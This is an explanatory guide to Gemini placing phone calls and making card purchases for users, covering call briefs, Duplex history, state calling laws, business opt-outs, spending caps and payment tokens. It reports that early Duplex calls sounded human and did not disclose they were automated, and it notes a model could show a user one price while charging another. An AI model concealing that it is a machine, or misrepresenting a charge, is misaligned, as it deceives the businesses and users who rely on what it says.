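Faisal (2026) explains in *Google's Gemini Can Now Phone Businesses for You* that Gemini can call when no website or booking form will handle the request. Duplex worked similarly in 2019, when Google Assistant, the company's older voice helper, first looked for a table through online booking partners and phoned the restaurant only if that failed (Fortune, 2019). Cost may be one reason some restaurants stay off those services. The Verge found that OpenTable charged at least 25 cents per diner for each completed reservation, and $249 a month plus a dollar per diner for a plan that could text guests.

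Suppose someone wants dinner for four at 7:00 on Friday, December 11, at a restaurant that takes bookings only by phone. They type the request in the Gemini app or on its website, and Gemini shows the number it will dial and the information it will share. According to GeekRadar's *Gemini can take a later table* (2026), Gemini calls only verified US businesses with US numbers, and the user's device must be set to English.

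The phone number is worth a quick check, especially for a chain, because Gemini could book a table at the wrong branch. The call brief, which contains the instructions and personal details that the user approves before Gemini dials, is worth more time. A user who only wants the opening hours hardly needs a brief, because any answer completes the task, but a restaurant can respond to a booking request with a counteroffer.

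A good brief for this dinner might be: "Book a table for four on Friday, December 11, at 7:00 p.m. Any time up to 7:30 is fine. The table must be indoors, with room for a stroller. The name is Dana Reyes. Don't join a waiting list. If they want a deposit, ask how much it is, how to pay it and how long they'll hold the table."

Restaurants often ask for a phone number too, so the user can either include one in the brief or tell Gemini not to give one out. Gemini may repeat anything in the brief to a stranger on a recorded line, so it's best to leave out details the restaurant doesn't need, such as a home address.

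### What the restaurant hears

The restaurant needs no new software, because the call arrives on its ordinary phone line. At the start of the call, the person who answers hears that Google's AI assistant is calling on a recorded line. They can ask Gemini to stop, and the business can opt out of future calls.

Google didn't always make this so clear. Leviathan and Matias (2018) introduced the system in *Google Duplex*, a post with recordings in which Duplex sounded human, down to the "hmm"s and "uh"s. They wrote that Google wanted businesses to understand the purpose of a call and would experiment with how to achieve that. In November 2018, the news site VentureBeat recorded an early call to a restaurant, and The Verge's *Google is being vague with disclosure in early real-world Duplex calls* (2018) reported that Duplex never told the person on the line that it was an automated system. That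 recording contradicts Faisal's claim that Duplex has identified itself since its earliest public tests.

Someone at a small restaurant will probably answer the phone, but a larger business may play a recorded menu and then hold music. Gemini can wait on hold in Tasks, as it did on Woodward's errand. In a September test on Google's Pixel 11 phones, it also navigated automated menus, and it can presumably do the same in Tasks.

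### The 7:30 table and the deposit

The host says that 7:00 is full but 7:30 is free. Gemini can accept because the brief allows any time up to 7:30. If the brief had mentioned only 7:00, the offer would have fallen outside the plan. In that case, Google says, Gemini ends the call and reports back, according to GeekRadar. The user would have to approve the later time and have Gemini call again, and by then another customer might have the table.

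Then the host asks for a deposit of $20 per person, or $80 in all. Gemini can't give a card number or pay over the phone, whatever the brief allows. The card payments Google added to Tasks are for online purchases. Gemini can only find out the amount and the deadline and pass them on to the user, who can then call the restaurant and pay by card, pay online if the restaurant allows it, or eat somewhere else.

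The next table applies Google's rule to some likely answers. The outcomes are what the rule implies and don't come from recorded calls.

| The host's answer | With the full brief | With only "a table for four at 7:00" |
|---|---|---|
| "We have 7:30 inside." | Gemini accepts | Gemini ends the call and reports back |
| "We have 7:00 on the terrace." | Gemini declines | Gemini may accept, because nothing rules it out |
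| "I can put you on the waiting list." | Gemini declines | Gemini should report back, but might treat the list as a partial success |
| "We need an $80 deposit." | Gemini asks for the details and leaves the payment to the user | Gemini leaves the payment to the user, who may have to call to learn the details |
| "Does anyone have allergies?" | The brief has no answer, so the user may need to follow up | The same |

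The terrace is the most worrying answer because it fits the words of the brief but may not be what the user wants. The user gets to decide on an offer that falls outside the brief, but Gemini can book one that fits, and the user may not notice until they arrive in December and find their table outdoors.

### Reading the summary and transcript

When the call ends, Gemini provides a summary and a transcript. The summary is enough for a question about opening hours, but the transcript is worth reading after a booking because hosts often attach conditions. For example, a summary could wrongly present "We'll try to fit you in around 7:30" as a reservation. GeekRadar recommends checking what the restaurant agreed to, particularly if it could only offer a place on the waiting list.

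A transcript can also contain mistakes. Leviathan and Matias noted in 2018 that speech recognition makes more errors on phone calls, where people speak fast and background noise is often loud. Speech recognition has improved greatly since then, but if Gemini mistakes "seven fifteen" for "seven fifty", the transcript may repeat the error. A text or email confirmation from the restaurant is better evidence, and the user can ask for one in the brief.

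### Woodward's two dealerships

Woodward's errand was harder in one respect, because Gemini phoned two dealerships at the same time. Calling both at once saves time, since the two calls together take only as long as the longer one.

Simultaneous calls also create a risk of double booking. If both dealerships offer 8 a.m. on Friday, Gemini has to accept one and turn down the other. Newsroom America and Steele report a single appointment, so Gemini apparently avoided double booking, but neither explains how. A user who cares which business gets the job can set a rule, such as "take the earliest slot before 10, and if both have one, choose the closer dealership".

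To compare prices, a user could tell Gemini to collect offers from both dealerships and wait for a decision. This takes longer, because Gemini would have to call the chosen dealership again, and by then the slot might be gone.

A service desk also asks more questions than a restaurant. For a minivan with its check-engine light on, likely ones include:

- What is the mileage?
- Is the light steady or flashing?
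- Will the driver wait or leave the car?
- Does the driver agree to a fee for the diagnosis?

Gemini might find the mileage in an old service email, but it can't see the dashboard. It could agree to a $180 inspection without giving a card number, so the ban on phone payments might not prevent this, and the driver would have to pay on Friday. Sensible instructions would set a limit, such as "accept a diagnostic fee of up to $150, but don't agree to any repairs".

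Both examples are the kinds of calls Google expects. Blake (2026) reported in *Gemini Can Now Make Phone Calls for You, Canada Has to Wait* that when Google began its September test, its support document listed uses such as checking hours, asking about product availability and getting service quotes. In that test, Gemini couldn't share health information. It isn't clear whether Tasks has the same limit, so patients may still have to phone the doctor's office themselves.

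### How Duplex learned to handle new kinds of calls

The first version of Duplex could hold a conversation only on subjects Google had trained it on. In 2018 these were restaurant reservations, hair appointments and holiday opening hours. Leviathan and Matias called such subjects "closed domains" and considered restricting Duplex to them one of their key insights.

A reply in that version took three steps:

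1. Speech recognition turned the other person's words into text.
2. A recurrent neural network, a type of model that reads a sequence piece by piece, combined this text with features of the sound, the conversation so far and the facts of the errand. From these the system worked out a reply.
3. A speech synthesizer read the reply aloud.

The second step was the hardest. If a host says "OK for 4", the 4 may be the time or the number of guests, and telling which may depend on something said several sentences earlier. People also correct themselves mid-sentence. In one example from the 2018 post, a worker lists the opening hours for Friday through Sunday, stops, and then gives different hours for Sunday.

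Google trained the network on anonymized phone conversations. All the tasks shared this data, but each had its own model for understanding what people said. For a new kind of call, experienced operators monitored Duplex on real calls and corrected it until it was good enough to call alone. This was slow and expensive, and a model that could book tables still needed many new examples before it could handle another type of business.

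By 2022 Google was using LaMDA, a language model designed for dialogue, on live calls. According to GeekRadar's account of the Google Research post, ordinary software still guided each call and tracked its progress, while LaMDA handled unexpected wording. The call could now continue even if a host phrased an answer in an unusual way.

The current system can work from a written description of the job, including the alternatives the user would accept. Faisal reports that it runs on Gemini 4 models, including Hydrogen and Neon, which handle understanding, planning and conversation. Users can therefore make requests that don't fit a template, such as a table by the window or a car service at a time that doesn't clash with their calendar.

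This shifts some of the work to the user. In 2018, engineers and operators worked out in advance what could happen on a restaurant call. Gemini can now call a piano tuner even if nobody at Google has prepared for such a call, but its only information about what the user wants comes from the brief and the user's data. Its general knowledge probably includes the fact that a tuner may ask whether the piano is an upright or a grand, but it doesn't include which one the user owns.

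### Deciding when to speak

Unlike a booking form, a phone conversation also depends on timing. A host who goes quiet may have finished speaking or may be looking through the reservation book. A second voice may be a colleague joining the call or a customer at the counter. A caller can interrupt the host by speaking too soon, or seem to have hung up by waiting too long.

GeekRadar reports that Google uses specialist audio and timing models alongside Gemini to help the agent judge when to speak and when to let the other person talk. Separating timing from reasoning makes sense because a language model can take a moment to work out whether 7:30 fits the user's request, but Gemini has to stop almost at once if the host starts talking over it.

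Duplex faced the same trade-off between speed and care in 2018. People expect an instant response to a simple "hello?", so Duplex switched to faster, less reliable models when it detected that it had to answer quickly. In extreme cases it responded in less than a tenth of a second, without waiting for its main network. Google found that a longer delay sometimes sounded more natural after a complicated sentence. Duplex also used "hmm" and "uh" to let the other person know that it was still working on its answer.

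The meaning of a pause also depends on what came before it. After "Can you hold?", a one-second silence means something different from a two-minute one. A caller that treated every long silence as a dropped call would never get through to a busy dealership.

Leviathan and Matias suggested in 2018 that Duplex could make calls for people with hearing impairments and for those who don't speak the local language. Tasks can now help the first group, but it is less useful to the second because calls require a device set to English.

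### Earlier Google services that make calls

Google used Duplex in several products before adding it to Tasks. In Ask for Me, an experiment in Google Search, users in the US could request a service such as a tire change or a French manicure. The AI phoned nearby garages or nail salons and sent back a summary of prices and available appointments, according to The Decoder's *Google wants AI to make some of your phone calls again*. PhoneArena's *Google's "Ask for Me" is ready to call some stores for you* reports that it told each business it was an AI from Google.

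Search still offers a similar service through a button labelled "Have AI check pricing". The user fills in a form, Google calls several businesses, and an email with quotes usually arrives in about 30 minutes. According to Google's help page, the service doesn't make bookings, so the user still has to contact the chosen business.

In November 2025 Google added calls to shops. Someone who searches for a toy "near me" can ask Google to check whether a local store has it in stock (Google, 2025). They answer a few questions about the product and get a summary of the calls by text or email. On April 17, 2026, Google extended these calls to AI Mode, the chatbot-like version of its search engine (jetstream.blog, 2026).

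These services mostly gather facts, so a mistake usually leads to a wasted trip at worst. The Pixel 11 test, which began on September 24, 2026, let Gemini make commitments on the user's behalf. TechSpot's *Google's Gemini can now call businesses for you* (2026) lists orders, appointments and reservations among its uses. Lilly's *Google's Gemini Can Call Businesses And Wait On Hold* (2026) notes that the test was open to Pixel 11 owners in the US who paid for Gemini and used a trial version of Google's phone app.

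The test gave users more control during the call than Tasks seems to. They could follow a live transcript and join the conversation at any point, and Chen (2026) reports in *Pixel 11 Owners Get Gemini Business Calling* that they had to step in for payments. A user could easily pay the deposit that way, by joining the call and reading out a card number. GeekRadar's description of Tasks mentions a transcript only after the call. If users can't join calls in Tasks, they will have to ring the restaurant themselves to pay the deposit, and the host will have to find the booking again.

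### How often the calls succeed

Google's Scott Huffman said in Popular Science's *This is what it’s like to speak with Google’s reservation-making AI service* that Duplex, the old system, completed about four in five calls without human help. Human operators could take over the rest.

In 2019 Google told The New York Times that about 25 percent of Duplex calls began with a human caller. In another 15 percent, the AI began the call and a person stepped in later. Google said it used human callers when, for example, it wasn't sure whether a restaurant took reservations or suspected that the user was a spammer. The newspaper's reporters made four test bookings, and people handled three of the calls from start to finish. The AI made the fourth call alone, and the waiter who answered thought it went perfectly.

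Huffman was probably counting only calls that the AI began, which would help reconcile the two sets of figures. The AI began 75 percent of all calls. If the 15 percent refers to all calls, the AI handled 60 percent of them alone (100 − 25 − 15), which is exactly four in five of the calls it began. If the 15 percent refers only to the calls that the AI began, it finished 85 percent of those, or about 64 percent of all calls.

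None of these percentages measures how often users got a table. A human operator could complete a booking after the AI failed, and the restaurant could be full even when the AI handled the call without error. Google's *Duplex is getting smarter and making life a little easier*, written during the pandemic, reported more than a million completed bookings. That shows Duplex worked on a large scale, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of attempts.

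Even less information is available about the current system. GeekRadar points out that the Google Research post gives no booking-success rate for noisy restaurants. Neither Faisal nor Newsroom America reports any success rate or mentions whether human operators still help with difficult calls. The old percentages, from a 2018 model making restaurant bookings, are a poor guide to how Gemini 4 will perform, because it is a far better model but handles a much wider range of calls, including calls to piano tuners.

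A call can fail, however well Gemini speaks, because the business won't talk to an AI. Meta, the owner of Facebook, tested a similar service with its Muse AI, and businesses began hanging up when they realized an AI was calling. TechSpot reports that Meta then tried human contractors, but ran into privacy concerns and problems with some call center operators. Gemini identifies itself at the start of every call, so a business that dislikes AI callers can hang up before Gemini asks for anything. The user then has to call personally or try another business.

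## Where the calls are offered, and what a business can do about them

Gemini can phone businesses in 45 US states, but not in Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana or Nebraska. Google gives no reason for the exclusions in its published list. State laws on automated calls are the most likely cause, though they don't fully match the list. In the 45 states, a business can stop the calls by telling Gemini it doesn't want them or by changing a setting.

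### Whose location counts

The footnote to Google's announcement, which Rijo quotes, lists the five excluded states but doesn't make clear whether the customer's location or the restaurant's is what counts. Nebraska is excluded and Iowa isn't, so it's unclear whether Gemini can call a restaurant in Council Bluffs, Iowa, to book a table for someone just across the river in Omaha, Nebraska.

It isn't clear whether the state exclusions depend on the restaurant's location or the user's. Google's help page for businesses, *About automated calls from Google on behalf of customers*, lists the same five states as places where its calls from Search and Maps aren't available. Because the page is written for business owners, it suggests that the restaurant's location counts. In 2019, however, Fortune described an earlier list of exclusions by the location of the customer's phone. Whichever location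 decides the state exclusions, the user and the business must both be in the US.

It is safest to assume that Gemini won't place the call if either the user or the business is in an excluded state. Anyone near a state line can test this by asking for the call well before they need the table, because Gemini shows the number and the brief before it dials.

### A list that shrank and then grew

Four of the five excluded states used to have the service. Google opened Duplex to most of the country in March 2019 and extended it to nearly all the remaining states over the next two years.

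| Date | States without Duplex calls | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Indiana, Kentucky, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana, Nebraska, Texas | Fortune |
| April 2019 | The same list without Texas | 9to5Google |
| May 2019 | Kentucky, Louisiana | 9to5Google |
| April 2021 | Louisiana | The Verge |
| November 2026 | Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana, Nebraska | Rijo |

9to5Google reported the additions made in spring 2019. The Verge's *Google's AI reservation service Duplex is now available in 49 states* (2021) reported that only Louisiana still lacked the service, which Google blamed on local laws it didn't name. Google said it had added features, such as a number businesses could call back, to make Duplex legal in some states, and had waited for the law to change in others.

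That explains why the list got shorter, but not why Indiana, Minnesota, Montana and Nebraska came off it. An older copy of Google's help page lists the same five states but mentions only calls about services. Google added calls about products in November 2025, so it had probably dropped the four states from the list by then, a year before Tasks could make calls.

### State laws on automatic dialing

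Many states restrict what their statutes call automatic dialing-announcing devices, machines that dial a number and deliver a message. Legislators wrote most of these laws long before a machine could hold a conversation. The table compares the five excluded states with North Dakota and California, where Google offers the calls.

| State | Calls offered? | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota (Statutes 325E.27) | No | The person called must have agreed to the message, or a live operator must get their consent first |
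| Indiana (Code 24-5-14-5) | No | The same |
| Montana (Code 45-8-216) | No | No recorded messages for purposes that include selling and soliciting information, unless a live operator first gets permission |
| Nebraska (Automatic Dialing-Announcing Devices Act) | No | Users of the devices must register with the state's Public Service Commission or get a permit from it |
| Louisiana | No | Google cited local laws in 2021 but didn't identify them |
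| North Dakota (Century Code 51-28-02) | Yes | Nearly the same as Minnesota |
| California (Public Utilities Code 2874) | Yes | A live person must introduce the message and ask for consent |

A law like Minnesota's could stop Gemini from making these calls. It covers synthesized voices as well as recordings, and it requires consent before the message, whereas Google calls businesses unless they object. A human operator could open each call and ask permission, but Google would then need a person on the line for every booking.

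Google could answer that legislators were thinking of machines that ring thousands of numbers with one message, whereas Gemini rings a number that a customer has approved and has a conversation. A court might accept that, but a company could easily decide that a few states aren't worth a lawsuit.

This explanation doesn't account for North Dakota, which has almost the same rule as Minnesota and still gets the calls. California is easier to explain, because its law concerns prerecorded messages and Gemini generates its sentences during the call. But Montana's law also refers to recorded messages, and Montana is excluded.

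The dates don't fit well either. Minnesota's and Indiana's laws date from the 1980s, so they were already in force when Google introduced Duplex there in 2019. The change from human callers to automated ones can't fully explain this mismatch. Google told The Verge that Duplex had been 99 percent automated since October 2020, and all four states still had it the following April.

So the statutes are a plausible reason for Google to avoid at least four of the five states, but they don't prove why it did. A warning from a state official or new advice from Google's own lawyers could have led it to exclude the same states.

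### Why recording consent is a poor explanation

Some states let one participant record a call without telling the other, while others require everyone's consent. When Google published its first list in 2019, several outlets said this difference explained the gaps. nextpit gave it as the reason Duplex had reached only 43 states, and Inverse attributed a similar explanation to a Google spokesperson.

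The spokesperson's statement to Fortune mentions state and local laws but not recording. The Verge article that Inverse cites, which survives on techyes, does discuss recording, but The Verge raised the subject itself and then quoted the same general phrase about respecting the law. Inverse may have confused The Verge's discussion of recording with the spokesperson's statement.

In any case, the states without Duplex didn't match the states that require everyone's consent to recording. SlashGear's *Google Duplex Now Lets You Book Restaurants In More US States* lists California, Florida, Pennsylvania and Washington, four of the best-known states that require it, among the states with Duplex. Of the seven states without the service at the time, only Montana generally requires every party to know about the recording. A Slashdot reader pointed out in 2019 that several "2-party states" already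 had Duplex.

Google could also comply with recording laws by announcing that it was recording. In early testing, Duplex made that announcement only in states that required it, according to Scientific American. Gemini now makes it on every call. A host who hears it and keeps talking has generally consented, so recording law shouldn't stop Google from offering the calls in Montana, let alone Nebraska.

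### What federal law covers

The main federal law is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which enforces it, ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial, and made no exception for an AI that books tables. The FCC acted a few weeks after a robocall with a fake version of President Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters to skip the primary.

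Whether the act restricts a particular Gemini call depends mostly on the kind of phone that rings:

- **A business landline.** The act's consent rule for artificial voices covers homes, mobile phones and a few special lines, such as emergency numbers and hospital rooms. It doesn't cover an ordinary restaurant landline.
- **A mobile phone.** The consent rule applies here, even if the owner uses the phone for work. A dog groomer who runs a business from a cell phone therefore has more protection than a bakery with a landline.

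The customer's request doesn't count as consent, because the act requires consent from the party being called. Google could argue that the groomer consented by advertising the number. The FCC wrote in 1992 that people who knowingly give out their number have in effect invited calls to it, unless they instruct otherwise. It's unclear whether a court would apply this to an AI calling a number listed on a website. The argument would be much weaker once the groomer had told Gemini to stop calling. The act allows damages of $500 for each unlawful call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate.

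A separate, broader rule for artificial-voice messages requires the caller to identify itself at the beginning and give a phone number or address during or after the message. Gemini's opening disclosure meets the first requirement, and the call-back number that Google added to Duplex would help meet the second.

After the ruling, in August 2024, the FCC proposed a definition of AI-generated calls and a requirement to disclose them. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, that federal trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's reading of the act. A judge could therefore decide independently whether a conversational agent has an "artificial voice", though it would be hard to rule that it doesn't, since a computer generates every word.

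Telemarketing rules are mostly irrelevant to these calls because they protect people from callers who are trying to sell something, and Gemini usually calls for a customer who wants to buy.

### Recognizing a call

The opening disclosure is the best sign of a Gemini call. Caller ID is less useful, partly because Google has two calling features. Blake reports that in the September test on Pixel 11 phones, the call goes out from the customer's own number and Gemini gives the customer's name, so an employee who sees a regular customer's number may find an AI on the line.

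Google also makes automated calls that no customer has requested, to check a business's opening hours, ask whether a popular item is in stock, or map its phone menu, the "press 1 for service" recording that Gemini may later have to get through.

Scammers can also claim to be Google. Google doesn't charge businesses for these calls, so an owner has reason to be suspicious of anyone who asks for a fee to receive them or to stay on a list. A caller booking dinner doesn't need the restaurant's bank details or passwords.

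### How to stop the calls

The quickest way for a business to stop the calls is to ask during one. Google suggests saying "Please stop calling my business" or "Please remove my business from your list." Google doesn't list hanging up as a way to opt out, so a business that only hangs up may be called again when another customer makes a request.

The other way is through Business Profile, the free account in which owners manage how their business appears in Google Search and Maps. The owner opens the profile and chooses More, then "Business Profile settings", then "Advanced settings". Under "Google automated calls and text messages" there are three separate switches:

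| Switch | What turning it off should stop |
|---|---|
| Bookings and inquiries from customers | Calls to book, check a wait or ask about a price |
| Keep your profile up to date | Google's own calls and texts about opening hours and similar details |
| Post to your profile on your behalf | Automated contact about posts to the profile |

A restaurant that likes the bookings but is tired of confirming its hours can turn off only the second switch. This is an advantage over asking on the phone for the calls to stop, because an annoyed employee might stop calls that the owner wanted to keep.

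Google wrote these instructions for calls from Search and Maps, and the page doesn't mention Tasks. But Faisal also lists both methods for Tasks calls, and Newsroom America reports that businesses can opt out at any time. An owner who has changed the setting and still gets a Gemini call can repeat the request during the call and write down the date.

After a business opts out, people at Google may still phone occasionally to confirm its information. The business can opt out separately from calls that map phone menus by leaving a voicemail with its name and number at +1-650-206-5555. Google has a form for reporting any other problems.

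### Limits on repeated calls

Google says it limits how often it calls for the same information and avoids calling late at night or early in the morning. It doesn't publish the limit or the exact hours.

A limit on "the same info" helps more with questions than with bookings. One call can find out for 20 people when a hardware store closes on Christmas Eve, but a restaurant may get 20 calls if 20 people each want a table that night, because each request has a different time and party size. The Pixel 11 test has a daily limit for each user, but this wouldn't protect a popular restaurant from 20 different users.

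Tasks could make the problem worse by making calls almost effortless. A driver who would once have phoned two garages can now have Gemini ask several for a quote, and all but one spend time on a customer they don't get. A business can't tell from the disclosure how many competitors are getting the same call.

### What opting out may cost

A business that opts out may lose customers who would rather choose another one than make the call themselves. Google presents this as a benefit of taking part, telling owners that sharing information can encourage people to visit and buy.

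An owner can judge whether the calls are worth answering by keeping a tally of them, and of the bookings they bring, for a couple of weeks. Suppose a restaurant gets 15 Gemini calls a week, each call takes three minutes, and five of them lead to dinners worth $100 each. The calls take 45 minutes of staff time and bring in $500. Some of those diners would have phoned anyway, so the real gain is smaller, but the calls are probably still worth answering. If the 15 calls produce one booking and two no-shows, opting out looks much better. A repair shop with one mechanic might also value three uninterrupted minutes more than a restaurant does.

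Gemini phones when it can't book online, so a business that takes reservations online should get fewer calls without turning away customers who use Gemini. The booking service may charge for this, as OpenTable does. Keeping prices and holiday hours up to date online costs nothing and may prevent some of the simpler questions.

### Complaints and Google's replies

The best-documented complaint is that the calls seem like spam. The Verge found that restaurants often mistook Duplex for an automated sales call. The mistake is easy to make during a dinner rush, and when an employee hangs up, the restaurant loses a booking and the customer doesn't get the reservation.

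Early users also complained that some of Duplex's disclosures were too vague, according to the Verge article on techyes. The present wording addresses most of that complaint, but it helps little when an employee hears "automated" and hangs up before the sentence ends.

Google's other replies have been practical measures: a call-back number, opt-outs, limits on repeated calls and a form for reporting problems. Even with these, a business has to find the opt-out setting in advance or answer at least one unwanted call. For an owner who has never opened Business Profile, the simplest preparation is to tell whoever answers the phone what a Gemini call sounds like and whether to take the booking.

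## Letting Gemini pay by card

In the US, Gemini can buy things online with a card from the user's Google account. The user can set a spending cap, and Google designed Gemini to get the user's approval before it clicks Buy. Google hasn't explained whether the cap includes tax and shipping, so it's important to check the total before approving a purchase. Someone who approves the wrong item will usually have to return it under the shop's normal policy, because US card law gives much weaker protection against an agent's mistakes than against theft.

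### From the request to the receipt

A user can set a spending cap when making the request, though Newsroom America's account of Woodward's charger purchase doesn't mention one. Gemini asked Woodward about wattage and color. Wattage matters more, because a charger that suits a phone can be too weak for a laptop. A user can avoid a round of questions by naming the device in the request.

A low price that Gemini finds can depend on a subscription, since many shops show a "subscribe and save" price next to the one-time price. "Buy one, once, with no subscription" is a useful line in any shopping request.

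Gemini should stop and ask for approval once the basket is ready. This is the user's last chance to fix a mistake for free, so it's worth checking the model number, quantity, seller, total and delivery address, which may be out of date.

It isn't clear whether the "Always allow" setting can cover purchases. AlternativeTo's *Google Gemini can now handle real-world tasks* (2026) mentions the setting right after saying that Gemini asks for confirmation before buying, but doesn't explain whether a purchase can count as routine. It's safest to expect Gemini to ask every time. A scheduled task that reaches the Buy button while the user is asleep would then presumably wait until they wake up and confirm.

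After approval, Gemini checks out through Google Pay. According to PYMNTS's *Google's Agentic Wallet*, Gemini makes the decisions in Google's shopping products, Google Wallet stores the card details, and Google Pay makes the payment. If a shop doesn't accept Google Pay, Gemini will probably hand the checkout back to the user, who can type in the card number.

The receipt and tracking information go to Google Wallet. *Google Wallet adds Agents for Gemini purchases, starting with US profiles* (Rao and AssembleDebug, 2026) describes a new page called Agents that lists everything the user has bought through Gemini. The page requires a US payment profile. iPhone owners can open it in the Wallet app, but Android owners have to use the menu at the top left of wallet.google.com in a browser. Google was still releasing the page gradually in November, so some users may not see it yet. The shop's confirmation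 email is also worth keeping, because it normally has the order number needed for a return.

Two other Google buying features are easy to confuse with Tasks. Google's *Get help with your shopping in Gemini Apps* describes the first, a Buy button beside some products in ordinary Gemini chats. The second is "Buy for me", which Google also calls agentic checkout. Google says agentic checkout doesn't accept promo codes, but Gemini used a promo code for Woodward's charger. Tasks evidently works differently, so the rules for one may not apply to the other.

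### Does the cap include tax and shipping?

In a hypothetical case, a user sets a cap of $40 and Gemini finds a charger for $34.99. Sales tax of 8 percent adds $2.80 and shipping adds $5.99, for a total of $43.78. If the cap applies only to the item's price, Gemini can go ahead. If it applies to the total, the order is $3.78 over the cap and Gemini should stop.

Google calls it a "hard" cap, but neither Newsroom America nor AlternativeTo reports what it counts. There is some indirect evidence:

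- **The payment rules.** AP2, the protocol that Google uses for these purchases, lets a user limit the amount of a payment. That amount is the final charge, so a cap that Google applies through this limit would include tax and shipping.
- **"Buy for me".** Google says this feature buys only if the final price is no higher than the total the user confirmed. That again points to the whole charge.
- **Price tracking.** The same feature lets users set a target price and wait for a discount. Its review page, as Google describes it, shows the target next to the original and discounted prices, so the target probably refers to the item alone.

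The cap in Tasks most likely covers the whole charge, since that is what "spending" normally means, but this is an inference. A user can remove the ambiguity by writing "no more than $40 in total, including tax and shipping". With the tax and shipping above, that limit allows a charger priced at up to $31.49. A discount like Woodward's would also solve the problem, since $10 off the $34.99 charger brings the total down to $32.98.

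A user can also test the cap without buying anything by asking for an item priced just below it, letting Gemini fill the basket, and seeing whether it objects to the total. If Gemini asks for approval of $43.78 without mentioning the cap, the user can decline and knows not to rely on the cap.

Grocery spending is harder to cap because weighed items and substitutions can change the bill after checkout. An order that was $2 under the limit when the user approved it may end up over. It also isn't clear whether the cap on a repeating task applies to each run or to all runs combined. If nobody is watching a weekly task with a $60 cap, the user could be charged up to $60 every week or up to $60 in total, depending on which applies.

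### How payment tokens work

A payment token is a number that stands in for a real card number. Newsroom America reports that Google uses tokens for purchases in Tasks with "supported cards". The restriction matters because an ordinary Google Pay checkout doesn't always use a token. For some saved cards, Google sends the shop's payment company the real number in encrypted form.

The card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, usually issues the token after checking with the bank that issued the card. The network keeps a private record of which token belongs to which card. When Gemini buys a charger, the payment goes through these steps:

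1. Google Pay gives the shop a token, normally with a one-time code for that payment.
2. The shop's payment company sends both to the card network.
3. The network checks the code, looks up the real card number, and asks the bank to approve the charge.
4. The bank approves or declines, and the answer travels back to the shop.

Each company therefore gets a different part of the information:

| | Real card number | Token | What the user bought | Total |
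|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Card network | Yes | Yes | Usually not | Yes |
| Bank | Yes | Usually | Usually not | Yes |
| Google | Yes, if the user saved the card there | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A thief who steals a real card number can try it at thousands of online shops. A stolen token is much less useful, because the card network can restrict it to one shop, one agent or one purchase, and will normally refuse it without a fresh code. If a token leaks, the bank can cancel it without replacing the card, so the user doesn't have to give a new card number to the electric company and every subscription service.

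But a token protects only the card number. If Gemini picks a dishonest shop and the user presses Buy, the payment will still go through.

### Visa, Mastercard and American Express

Visa announced its program for agents, Visa Intelligent Commerce, in April 2025. The program turns the user's card into a token for a particular agent. The user can set conditions, such as a spending limit, and Visa can check an incoming payment against them. Agents can identify themselves to shops through Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which is meant to help shops tell a customer's assistant from a malicious bot.

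Nearly 50 AI companies were using Visa's arrangements in live products by October, and Visa expected the number to double within months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026). In September, however, Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, saw people using AI to shop but not yet to pay, as PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026) reported. Tasks is an early test of whether people will let AI pay for them.

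Mastercard's program, Agent Pay, also dates from April 2025. Mastercard registers and verifies agents before they can pay, and issues "agentic tokens" that let the bank see that an agent made the purchase. According to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026), Mastercard wants agents to use a token for the customer's chosen card so that the customer keeps that card's rewards. Newsroom America says users of Tasks keep their points, cashback and purchase protections.

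The networks also have a commercial reason for this. An agent could easily steer customers toward whichever payment method suits its developer, and the networks would lose business. PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Put Tokens in Charge of AI Commerce* (2026) argues that controlling the transaction now matters more than controlling the screen where people shop. A network that issues the token stays involved in the sale whichever assistant the customer uses.

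Reports differ on whether Gemini can already pay with American Express. Newsroom America lists it alongside Visa and Mastercard, while AlternativeTo says it will join "soon". AlternativeTo is probably right, because its wording is more specific and Rijo mentions only Visa and Mastercard tokens when summarizing the new payments. American Express has supported AP2 as a partner, so it may be added soon. American Express cardholders can check whether Gemini offers their card at checkout before relying on it for a purchase.

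Google says it works with the card networks on tokens. The reports on Tasks don't mention Intelligent Commerce or Agent Pay by name, so some features of those programs may not apply to purchases by Gemini.

### The signed records in AP2

When a person clicks Buy, the shop and the bank can reasonably assume that the person wanted the item, but they can't assume this when software clicks. Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 to give them evidence that the user wanted the purchase. It later gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for secure sign-in. *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* announced this along with version 0.2, which added support for purchases that an agent makes while the user is away.

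The protocol's main tool is the mandate, a digitally signed record of what an agent may do. The signature lets others check who issued the record and whether anyone has changed it. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop, while a payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Each can be open, setting conditions for a future purchase, or closed, approving a particular one.

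| Record | What it contains | A dispute it can help settle |
|---|---|---|
| Open checkout mandate | Acceptable items, quantities and shops | "I didn't ask for this kind of charger" |
| Closed checkout mandate | The final basket, with the shop's signature | "The shop sent something else" |
| Open payment mandate | Spending limits and permitted cards | "The agent spent more than I allowed" |
| Closed payment mandate | The shop, the card and the exact amount | "The charge is higher than the one I approved" |
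| Checkout and payment receipts | Whether the order and the payment succeeded | "I paid, but the shop has no order" |

If the user is present, the purchase needs only the closed mandates. The shop signs the basket, and the user sees and approves the basket and the total. The approval screen has to run on ordinary software, without a language model. Otherwise a model could mistakenly show the user $34.99 while requesting $43.78 from the bank.

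The payment mandate contains a hash of the basket, a code calculated from its contents. This links the payment to the goods without showing the bank what the user bought. If a shop changed even one digit of the basket after approval, the hashes would no longer match.

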